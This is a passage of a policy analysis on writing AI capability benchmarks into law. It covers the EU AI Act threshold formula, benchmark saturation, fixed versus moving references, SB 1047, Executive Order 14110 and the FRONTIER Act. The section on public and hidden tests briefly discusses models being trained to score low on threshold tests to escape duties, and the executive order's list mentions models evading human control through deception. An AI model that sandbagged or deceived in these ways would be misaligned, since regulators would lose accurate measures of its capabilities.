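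In the paper's results, 14 of the 33 models pass the MMLU-Pro cut-off, 11 of those also pass the science and mathematics cut-offs, and nine reach GPT-4o's score. The count of 11 assumes that missing either the science or the mathematics cut-off ends the process, but the wording is unclear. If a model had to miss both, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model would continue because each misses only one, though their overall scores are too low anyway.

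Screening can also drop a strong model from further testing by mistake. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro in the authors' run because it repeatedly reached its text limit before submitting an answer. Vals AI measured 83.2 percent for a model of the same name. The authors acknowledge the fault and call their table a proof of concept, but in a real screening the same mistake would have ended the process at the first cut-off.

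They therefore want the regulator to publish exact instructions. For the four question-based tests, the model would get no worked examples and would reason step by step, and all the tests except MMLU-Pro would use the average of three runs. For the software tasks, the model would get a command line, Python and an editing tool.

The benchmark set also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 93.18 percent. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the tester used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the score falls to 55.56 percent if refusals count as failures. That choice changes the formula's result by 1.23 points, a quarter of the maximum. The higher figure also includes the older model's answers, which would matter if a regulator had to classify each model separately.

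The cut-offs now exclude very few models. In September 2026, 130 of the 138 entries in Vals AI's MMLU-Pro table scored above the 65 percent cut-off, and 131 of the 138 in its GPQA-diamond table scored above the 40 percent cut-off.

### How much room is left at the top

A model that answered everything correctly would score 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, is already close to that. Vals AI reports that it scored 95.45 percent on GPQA-diamond and 90.99 percent on MMLU-Pro, which together contribute 5.49 points before the 5.25 is subtracted. An exact score would also need results for MATH level 5 and HumanEval. Gemini would score 4.35 if it matched OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model on both tests in the 2025 study, and 4.52 if it got perfect marks on both.

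| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (threshold) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| o3-mini (best in the study) | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low assumption | 91.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 4.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high assumption | 91.0% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% | 4.52 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.90 |

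The Gemini figures are approximate because Vals AI put five worked examples in its MMLU-Pro prompts, while the proposal calls for none. Even so, Gemini closes between 86 and 90 percent of the gap between GPT-4o and a perfect score. A better model could score at most 0.55 points higher.

The leading models' scores are also close together. If we assume perfect marks on the two missing tests, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 4.49, which is 0.03 behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about two questions on GPQA-diamond. Yet when Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, updated its index of harder tasks in September, Claude Fable 5.1 came first and Google was only seventh among the developers. The formula still separates any of these models from GPT-4o, but it can't reliably identify the most advanced ones, which the Act's definition requires.

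### Applying the saturation rule

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a test once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. On MMLU-Pro, the three best scores in September 2026 were 92.38, 91.59 and 91.50 percent. On GPQA-diamond, they were 95.45, 95.20 and 94.70 percent. If the ceiling is 100 percent, neither test is saturated, so a regulator who followed the rule literally would keep both.

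Testers have reached the opposite conclusion. Vals AI has archived both GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro as saturated, and Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA-diamond from its index for the same reason. With its default settings, the saturation index from the previous section also gives high scores, about 0.97 for GPQA-diamond ("very high") and 0.72 for MMLU-Pro ("high").

Much of the disagreement comes from the ceiling, which can be below 100 percent if some questions are mislabelled. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that GPQA-diamond had such questions and would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for them. The best model now misses nine of the 198 questions on average. If all nine are faulty, the real ceiling is 95.45 percent and the test is saturated. If only eight are, the ceiling is 95.96 percent, the third model is 1.26 points below it, and the test stays in the set. The decision to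 retire the test could therefore depend on an expert's opinion of a single question. For MMLU-Pro to count as saturated, the regulator would have to find about 900 faulty questions.

Comparable late-2026 scores are harder to come by for the other four tests, so the results for them are less certain:

| Test | Evidence | Does it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Third-best score 91.5% | No, unless the ceiling is about 92.5% or lower |
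| GPQA-diamond | Third-best score 94.7% | No, unless the ceiling is about 95.7% or lower |
| MATH level 5 | Best score 95.2% in early 2025; top five above 98% on MATH-500, a related set | Unclear, possibly yes |
| HumanEval | Top three 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9% in early 2025 | Not then; plausibly now |
| SWE-bench Verified subset | Leading models above 90% on the full set | Unclear |
| MLE-bench "lite" | No comparable top three | Unclear |

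HumanEval did not meet the rule even on the 2025 results, although Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought it was plausibly saturated. Their judgement was probably better than their rule here, because a test can stop distinguishing between models long before three of them score within a point of the maximum.

The rule works worst on the subset of SWE-bench Verified. The subset has only 50 problems, so each is worth two percentage points. On a single run, all three models would have to solve every problem to come within one point of 100 percent. A representative sample of 50 would also contain about eight of the problems that OpenAI found to be flawed. Unless the regulator lowered the ceiling, the subset might never count as saturated.

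A regulator would also need scores for new models. Vals AI no longer runs its archived tests on new releases, and neither of its tables includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Nobody can apply the rule without scores for the three most capable models, so the regulator would have to run the old tests itself or require developers to do so.

### A new edition every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected their list to become outdated and recommended reviewing it every six months to replace saturated tests, reset the thresholds and revise the instructions for running the tests. Their results date from around February 2025 and the JRC published them that October, so by the six-month schedule the formula was already overdue for an update when it appeared.

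New tests would also require a new formula. Even if the tests stayed the same, adding recent models to the table would change the averages and spreads used to calculate the weights. A score of 0.99 in one edition would not mean the same as 0.99 in the next, so the regulator would need a way to convert scores between editions.

The thresholds would move because the Act's definition is relative. Under the proposal, each new threshold would fall between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it. But someone must first decide which models belong in that group, because the formula doesn't determine this.

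Some models would then leave the regulated class without having changed. By July 2025, the authors already considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. Their table lists o1-preview, an early version of o1, with a score of 2.79. If that score had become the threshold, only two of the nine models that reached GPT-4o's score would have stayed in the class: o1-preview and o3-mini. The other seven, including GPT-4o, would have left.

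There is a good argument for letting models leave the strictest tier as the threshold rises. Qwen 3.8 27B, a comparatively small model, scores 84.34 percent on MMLU-Pro and 88.89 percent on GPQA-diamond, according to Vals AI. Its combined score would be about 2.7 even if it did no better than GPT-4o on the other two tests. If the threshold were still 0.99, the strictest tier would by now include many models that are far from the frontier, which the Act's wording does not support.

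However, a model can do the same harm after it leaves the class as before. If the duties exist because of what the model can do, a rival's progress is a poor reason to lift them. A fixed threshold would suit that purpose better but fit the Act's definition less well. Hobbhahn and colleagues follow the definition, which is reasonable for a study of how to apply it.

### Public tests and hidden tests

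Hobbhahn and colleagues propose public tests so that developers can check whether a model is likely to count. But publishing the questions makes contamination more likely. They would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations.

The ban covers both directions because a high score here brings extra duties, so a developer may prefer a low one. It could train the model to do badly on the chosen tests or make little effort to get its best performance. According to the paper, concern for reputation should discourage this, since customers would take a low score as a sign of a weak model. That argument was reasonable when every developer advertised its GPQA-diamond score, but it is weaker once testers have retired the test and fewer customers look at the result. A firmer safeguard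 is the paper's proposal that the regulator's own result should take precedence if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the developer said it used.

The paper also suggests hidden questions, which the regulator could keep on its own system and let developers access through an interface. Artificial Analysis has moved in this direction and plans to go further. Its September update doubled the weight of private, held-out material to 40 percent of the index to make the results harder for developers to game.

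Hidden tests reduce contamination, but they make self-assessment harder. A developer that can't see the questions can't check whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a faulty question, and it has to trust the regulator's marking. It may also have to give the regulator access to an unreleased model to get a score. In CritPt, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, only the solutions count as held out. A regulator could adopt the same compromise by publishing the questions and withholding the answers. Developers could then inspect the test and run it on their own systems, but they would have to submit the model's answers to learn its score.

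## Ways to write a test into law

The formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU AI Act would need a new edition every six months, while a statute can go years without an amendment. What happens in between depends largely on how the law refers to the test. Drafters can choose from five techniques:

- A fixed reference names one edition of a test, and only that edition counts.
- A moving reference names a test and applies to whichever edition is current.
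- A general phrase, such as benchmarks "commonly used" in the field, leaves readers to work out which tests count.
- A described capability puts the ability into words, and an agency picks the tests.
- A default figure applies from the start and stays in force until an agency replaces it.

The frontier AI laws now in force don't name a test, so the real examples in this section come from a vetoed California bill, a rescinded executive order and older US product safety rules.

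### Fixed references and the federal rule

US federal agencies can make a document legally binding by citing it in a regulation instead of reprinting it, which is called incorporation by reference. The reference must be fixed, so it covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, not later amendments or revisions (1 CFR 51.1(f), 2018). The regulation must give the document's title, date and edition (eCFR). To adopt a later edition, an agency normally has to propose the change, take public comments and issue a new rule.

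Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* defends this restriction. It draws on a study she wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. With a fixed edition, companies can tell which text binds them. The agency also has to judge each new edition, which may not be as good as the last. If the reference updated automatically, a private publisher would in effect be writing the regulation, which could raise a constitutional problem.

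The drawback is that agencies fall behind on updating the standards they cite. When Bremer wrote, federal regulations incorporated standards more than 9,500 times, and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Manufacturers tend to build to the newest edition, so a company might not be able to buy equipment that complied with the old one.

A capability test can become outdated in the same way. A regulation that cited the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would still apply them today, including the flawed ones, although OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. Developers would know exactly which problems counted, but they might have to run the test themselves because independent testers had dropped it. The regulation would also need exact instructions for running the test, because the edition alone would not determine the score.

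The rule in 1 CFR 51.1(f) applies to agencies, so Congress and state legislatures can refer to tests in other ways.

### Workarounds for an outdated edition

Bremer interviewed officials at 12 federal agencies, several of which had found ways to reduce the effects of an old reference. These methods work better for cranes and life jackets than they would for AI thresholds.

Bremer advises against putting only a general requirement in the regulation and listing the standards in a non-binding appendix or guidance document, even though the agency could then change the list without a public comment period. If the listed standard is optional, the agency may struggle to penalise a company that ignores it. If companies have to follow it in practice, the public has lost its chance to comment. The first problem is especially awkward for a test that decides which models fall under a law, because a developer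 whose model crossed the score in the guidance could argue that the regulation's general wording still did not cover the model.

Bremer is more favourable to equivalence findings, in which an agency accepts compliance with a newer edition of a standard in place of the old one. For example, the Coast Guard approves marine equipment before manufacturers sell it. A manufacturer whose design follows a newer standard can still get approval by showing that the item is at least as effective as one that meets the regulation. The manufacturer, who wants the approval and knows the product, therefore has to demonstrate equivalence.

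The same approach could have suited Virginia's old facial recognition law, under which a high score earned permission to sell. It suits a law like the EU AI Act much less, because a high score there brings extra duties, so a developer would offer results from a newer test only if they made the model look weaker. The agency could prevent this selective reporting by specifying in advance which newer tests it accepts and what score counts as equivalent, but that is most of the work of updating the reference.

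Agencies can also enforce an outdated rule leniently. When an employer breaks a rule only by following a newer edition of a standard than the rule cites, OSHA inspectors may issue a notice of a "de minimis" violation, meaning one with no direct bearing on safety. The employer avoids a more serious citation but still has a violation on record. Other agencies decline to act, which leaves no such record but is less transparent. Both approaches can only relax a rule. A regulator can leave a developer alone if an outdated AI test wrongly covers its harmless model, but it cannot act under the rule against the developer of a dangerous model that the test misses.

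The last of these methods, direct final rulemaking, does change the reference. An agency publishes the new rule with an effective date, and the rule stands unless somebody files an adverse comment. The Federal Aviation Administration generally allows 60 days for comments and ignores frivolous ones. The federal pipeline safety agency's regulations list adopting a standard's latest edition as a suitable use. But one serious objection can stop the process, so it works only for changes that nobody seriously opposes. A new AI test that brought several companies under an audit requirement would almost certainly draw an objection.

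### Moving references with a veto

A moving reference needs no update from the legislature or the agency, because the publisher's newest edition becomes the legal test as soon as it appears. Its main weakness is that the legal standard can therefore change without anyone in government deciding to change it. If the new edition is harder, for example, a pass mark of 80 percent becomes harder to reach.

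A law that cites the latest edition of a test also relies on the publisher to produce new editions. When SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful test, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so a law that cited "the latest edition of SWE-bench Verified" would still have used the 2024 problems. If OpenAI had revised SWE-bench Verified instead, it would have been changing the legal test for its own AI models.

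Congress tried a compromise for toys. A 2008 statute made a safety standard from ASTM International, a private standards organisation, binding on toy makers. ASTM must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it proposes a revision. The revision becomes law 180 days after the notice unless the Commission decides within the first 90 days that the change doesn't improve safety. If the Commission rejects the revision, the existing edition stays in force.

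For swimming pool drain covers, Congress set the opposite default. The publisher must again notify the Commission of a revision, but the revision becomes binding only if the Commission finds it in the public interest and gives the public 30 days' notice. If the Commission were too busy or understaffed to act, a new toy standard would take effect, but the old drain cover standard would stay in place.

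The drain cover version seems safer for an AI threshold. A revised benchmark can accidentally change the legal threshold by a lot, and 90 days is a short time to find out by how much. The drawback is that an outdated test will stay in force if the agency never looks at the new edition.

Bremer proposes a more general procedure that would reduce the agency's workload. Anyone who wanted an update would file a petition listing the changes in the new edition and explaining why they serve the regulation's purpose. If the agency agreed, it could issue a direct final rule and answer any critical comment in writing instead of having to restart the rulemaking. Benchmark makers and outside testers are well placed to write these petitions because they are usually the first to notice that a test has stopped working.

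### "Commonly used" benchmarks in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows how a general phrase might have worked for AI. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a 10^26 FLOP model "in 2024". Developers would have judged performance by "benchmarks commonly used" to measure the general ability of leading models, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

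The second route was meant to keep the bill current as developers learned to do more with less compute. It named no test, so if the field replaced a worn-out benchmark with a better one, the bill's wording would have applied to the new one without being changed.

The problem is the comparison with 2024. The same paper estimates that the most capable models then were trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, half the amount in the bill. Developers would therefore have had to compare a new model with one that nobody had yet built. Even if the reference had been a real 2024 model, somebody would have had to run it on each new benchmark, and its developer might have withdrawn it by then.

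Saturated benchmarks would have made matters worse, because people may keep using a benchmark for some time after it saturates, and a small model can then look "similar" to a much stronger one. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a similar concern, that the provision could gradually cover smaller models.

It was also unclear who would decide which benchmarks counted. The February 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) referred to industry best practices and standard-setting organisations. The May version dropped that wording and named no one else to decide, so a disagreement between a developer and the state could have ended up in court.

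The February text also used benchmarks for exemptions. A developer could avoid many of the duties if its model would score lower on "all benchmarks relevant" to the definition than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The text did not list these benchmarks, so the developer could not be sure it had checked them all. A single saturated benchmark could also have blocked the exemption if the two models tied on it.

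The next amendment to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on 5 June 2024, replaced the benchmark route with a requirement that a model's training compute cost more than $100 million. The benchmarks had brought models below 10^26 FLOP into the bill's scope, whereas the cost requirement could only remove models above that threshold.

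### A described capability in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, combined a described capability with a default figure. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", public health or safety. The order gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
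- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

A description like this can outlast any particular test. If a set of biology questions saturates, the order's wording still identifies the ability that a replacement should measure. But the definition also required "at least tens of billions of parameters", which could have gone out of date, because a smaller model with the same dangerous abilities would not have been covered.

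Developers could not easily tell from the description whether they had to report to the government, so the order told the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until it did, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Commerce had wide discretion and could have kept a compute figure, chosen a capability test or used both.

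President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive orders are quick to amend, but a new president can revoke one in a day.

His own order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, leaves even more to officials, who set its threshold for cyber capabilities through a classified process. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The order also contains no default for the period before officials set one. This matters little while companies take part voluntarily, but a binding law with the same gap would impose duties before any developer could tell whether they applied.

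### A default in the final SB 1047

The final version of SB 1047 avoided such a gap. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, has two starting thresholds. The first is 10^26 FLOP for training a new model, at a cost above $100 million. The second is 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, at a cost above $10 million.

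From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures and would have had to update them every year. If it missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change.

The agency could change the two compute figures but could not add a capability test. Only new legislation could change the $100 million floor, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

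That floor could have undermined the agency's updates. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million and the price of compute then halves. Only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then cost enough for the law to cover them. If the agency became worried about smaller models and lowered its figure to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the change would have no effect, because a model trained with that much compute would cost only about $25 million.

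A law that lets an agency change the pass mark but not the test could stop working once the test saturates. US export controls on supercomputers failed in a similar way. The controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts. In the 1990s, the government repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers became faster. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls did little.

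SB 1047's default never took effect because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Neither version of the bill became law and the 2023 executive order was short-lived, so there is no real record of how their wording would have aged.

### One clause written five ways

To compare the ways of writing a test into law, suppose that in 2027 a legislature wants an outside audit of every model that solves chemistry problems about as well as an experienced chemist. The legislature has a 500-question Chemistry Test on which experienced chemists average 80 percent, and three models reach that score.

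By 2029 the test is saturated. The best models all score 97 or 98 percent, and 30 models score at least 80. The publisher releases a harder edition on which experienced chemists average 50 percent. The same 30 models reach 50 percent, but the best of them gets only 72. The number of audits now depends on the drafting:

| Technique | The law requires an audit of a model that... | Models audited after the new edition |
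|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | scores at least 80 percent on the Chemistry Test, 2027 edition | 30 |
| Moving reference | scores at least 80 percent on the latest edition of the Chemistry Test | None |
| General phrase | scores at least 80 percent on commonly used chemistry benchmarks | 30 or none, depending on which edition counts |
| Described capability | solves chemistry problems about as well as an experienced chemist, judged by tests and scores that the agency sets | 30 if the agency has set a suitable test and score; otherwise unclear |
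| Default figure | scores at least 80 percent on the 2027 edition, until the agency sets another test and score | 30 |

The fixed reference still works here even though the test is saturated. The legislature wanted to audit every model at the level of an experienced chemist, and the old edition still identifies those models. It would fail if the legislature later added a stricter tier for the two or three strongest models, because a saturated test can't separate them from the rest.

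The moving reference works worst, because the law stops covering all 30 models on the day the publisher releases its new edition, although none of them has become less capable. Under the general phrase, a developer whose model scores 97 percent on the old edition and 60 percent on the new one will argue that only the new edition is still in common use. The regulator will argue that the old one is too, and neither is clearly wrong.

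When the law describes the capability, the result depends on the agency. A regulation that cites the 2027 edition still works. The agency can also adopt the new edition, provided it lowers the required score to about 50 percent. If it keeps 80 percent, the regulation has the same problem as the moving reference. If the agency has never chosen a test, developers have only the description to go on.

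Now suppose the answers to the 2027 edition leak in 2030, and 15 weak models pass because they memorized them. Under the fixed reference, their developers must pay for audits until the legislature amends the law. Under the default, the agency can switch to the newer edition at 50 percent, as long as its answers have stayed out of training data. If the agency does nothing, the 15 unnecessary audits continue, but the 30 capable models remain covered.

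The default alone gives the agency little guidance on what a new test should measure. A drafter can solve this by putting a description of the capability in the same clause as the default, as Executive Order 14110 did. The clause would require audits of models that match an experienced chemist, and a model would count as matching one if it scored 80 percent on the 2027 edition, until the agency chooses another test and score. Developers could then check their models from the first day, and a court could compare any replacement test with the capability the legislature described.

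## How governments and agencies update a test

A power to replace an outdated test helps only if someone uses it. The European Commission has had the power to update the EU AI Act's thresholds and benchmarks since August 2024, but nearly two years later the compute threshold was still the original 10^25 FLOP. A bill in the US Congress would let a federal official raise thresholds but never lower them. In California, officials can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a new statute to adopt them.

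### What the European Commission can change

The AI Act lets the Commission update parts of the law by delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends its non-essential details. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes two powers that matter for capability tests:

- Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds in Article 51, such as 10^25 FLOP, and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology changes.
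- Article 52(4) lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it considers when it places a model in the strictest tier by its own decision.

Naming tests in Annex XIII would easily fit the wording of Article 52(4), since it would only make the annex's existing reference to "benchmarks and evaluations" more specific. But the annex guides the Commission's own decisions, so a developer could not use it to classify a model with certainty.

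Article 51(3) clearly lets the Commission replace 10^25 with another figure. It is less clear whether the word "supplement" also lets the Commission set a binding pass mark, such as a rule that any model scoring 80 percent on a named test has high-impact capabilities. The provision refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no figure, so the legislature may have expected the Commission to add some. A developer whose model met a new pass mark could still argue that only the legislature may set one.

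The Commission also has a lot of freedom over timing. Under Article 51(3), it must adopt delegated acts "when necessary", but it has no deadline for checking whether they are. Article 112 requires a yearly review of the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but the thresholds for general-purpose models come up only in the evaluation of the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that.

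### How a delegated act takes effect

Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission drafts the act. It has no deadline.
2. It consults experts whom each member state has chosen. It usually also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three months, and the wait ends early if both confirm that they won't object.
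5. If neither has objected, the act enters into force.

Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act alone, but neither can amend it. If Parliament liked only four of the six tests in an act, it would have to accept all six or reject the whole act. To object, Parliament needs the votes of more than half of all its members, including those who don't vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. The national experts in step 2 have no veto, but the Commission has good reason to listen to them because their governments sit in the Council.

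Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but any delegated act already in force would stay in force. Otherwise, the delegation lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal at least three months before it ends.

This procedure is fairly quick by legislative standards but slow for updating a benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted a new edition of their test set every six months. The objection period alone would last six months if extended, so the Commission would have to start on each edition before the previous one had taken effect.

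### Guidelines and single-model decisions

The Commission has two faster tools, though neither can change the 10^25 threshold.

Under Article 96 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can issue guidelines on how to apply the Act and update them whenever it considers this necessary. Parliament and the Council have no objection period. The guidelines can include figures that are not in the Act. For example, the July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models gave 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission could similarly publish a list of tests it considers when deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and revise the list twice a year.

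Such a list would be useful to developers but would not bind them. Bremer saw the same weakness in US guidance documents. The Commission uses guidelines to explain how it reads the law, but the EU's courts can read it differently.

The Commission can also place a single model in the strictest tier by a decision under Annex XIII. It could base that decision on a benchmark published the week before, because the annex doesn't limit it to particular tests. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

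This would suit an emergency, such as a small model that is unexpectedly good at designing pathogens. As a general way of updating tests, it has two drawbacks. Developers would learn which test counted only after the Commission had applied it to another developer. The Commission would also need enough staff to examine models one at a time, and its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

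### What the Commission has done so far

In the summer of 2025, the Commission was already planning to revise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission was due to brief the member states on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

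LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that MLex saw in February 2026, which listed the Commission's priorities for the year. The top priority was a measure on enforcement procedure and fines for general-purpose models. The review of the compute threshold was also on the list, but the Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether that work would be delayed beyond 2026.

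The systemic-risk criteria are presumably those in Annex XIII, where the Commission could most easily name capability tests. If so, the Commission had kept the work on compute and put off the work on benchmarks. That is understandable for a small team, since a new compute threshold requires one number, whereas a set of tests would require instructions, reference scores and regular new editions. But this choice leaves efficient models below the compute threshold without a clear rule.

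Even the compute review moved slowly. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a new figure, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the old one within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, dated 30 July 2026, still has the old figure, 10^25. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has neither proposed a delegated act under Article 51(3) nor placed any model in the strictest tier because of its capabilities. The Act requires it to publish a list of the models in that tier, so any such placement should eventually become public.

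More than ten months passed between the September briefing and Osborne Clarke's July text. The objection period can last at most six months, so Parliament and the Council can't be the main cause of the delay. They had nothing to object to. The delay was in the first stage, which has no deadline.

In 2026, EU legislators amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. They also kept the Article 97 procedure and only added two unrelated powers to its list, one for AI in regulated products and one for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

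A full amendment can be quick. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026, less than eight months later. The original Act took about three years, from a proposal in 2021 to publication on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators hurried in 2026 partly because duties for high-risk systems were about to apply while most of the supporting standards were still missing. They would probably take longer to respond to a saturated benchmark, because it creates no such deadline.

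### How a US agency changes a rule

U.S. federal agencies normally have to propose a rule change and take public comments, a process called notice and comment. The law sets no minimum comment period, but 30 to 60 days is common. The agency must then explain the final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

Several bodies can stop or delay the change. The White House reviews important rules before publication, often for up to 90 days at the proposal stage and again at the final stage. Opponents can then sue, and a court can cancel the rule if the agency ignored a serious comment or explained its decision badly. Congress can overturn a rule by joint resolution if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

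No law sets how long this process should take. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. OSHA is an extreme case because it must meet unusually heavy evidence requirements, and replacing a test should involve less work than writing a new standard. But even 15 months would be a long time for a test, given that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified only 18 months after releasing it.

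### The FRONTIER Act's updating clause

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license private assessors, would create a new official called the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its coverage depends on compute, revenue and spending, and the Under Secretary could change those thresholds by notice and comment. The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets four conditions:

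- The Under Secretary may only increase a threshold.
- Each one should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't.
- The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons.
- A change takes effect no earlier than 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise from then on.

The first two conditions can conflict. In setting the thresholds, the Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The model would fall below the bill's figure of 10^26, and only Congress, not the Under Secretary, could extend the bill to cover it.

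The bill's emergency powers wouldn't cover models below the compute threshold either. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it is a "frontier model", meaning one above the threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

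Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it still has a sensible reason behind it, because businesses have less to fear from an official who can release them from duties than from one who can impose duties on new companies. Training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover many ordinary models. The bill deals with that problem well but does nothing about small, efficient models.

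The Under Secretary would also have some influence over the tests that covered developers face. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete. Revocation could remove a bad test without a new rule, but the assessor would lose its whole licence. The bill also doesn't define "obsolete" or require anyone to supply a replacement test.

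A gentler option might be the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which the Under Secretary would write within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review every year. These requirements must cover how developers assess dangerous capabilities, so the Under Secretary could probably use them to require a particular test, although the bill doesn't mention this.

### Status of the bill and its rivals

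Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, where it remained in early September.

In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for another approach, without bill text. Under her plan, NIST would write standards for frontier models and update them as risks change, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously (Roll Call (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in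 AI safety framework*).

Cantwell's plan would give an agency much more control over tests than the FRONTIER Act would. NIST already runs tests and could revise them as it learned. But the principles leave open whether each revision would need notice and comment, which could determine whether the delay is weeks or years.

An older Senate proposal, which never became law, was more cautious. It also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. The Secretary would have had to base those recommendations on whether models were capable of posing chemical, biological and similar risks, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would therefore have moved the law towards a capability test over time,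 but Congress would have had to approve each step.

### California and New York

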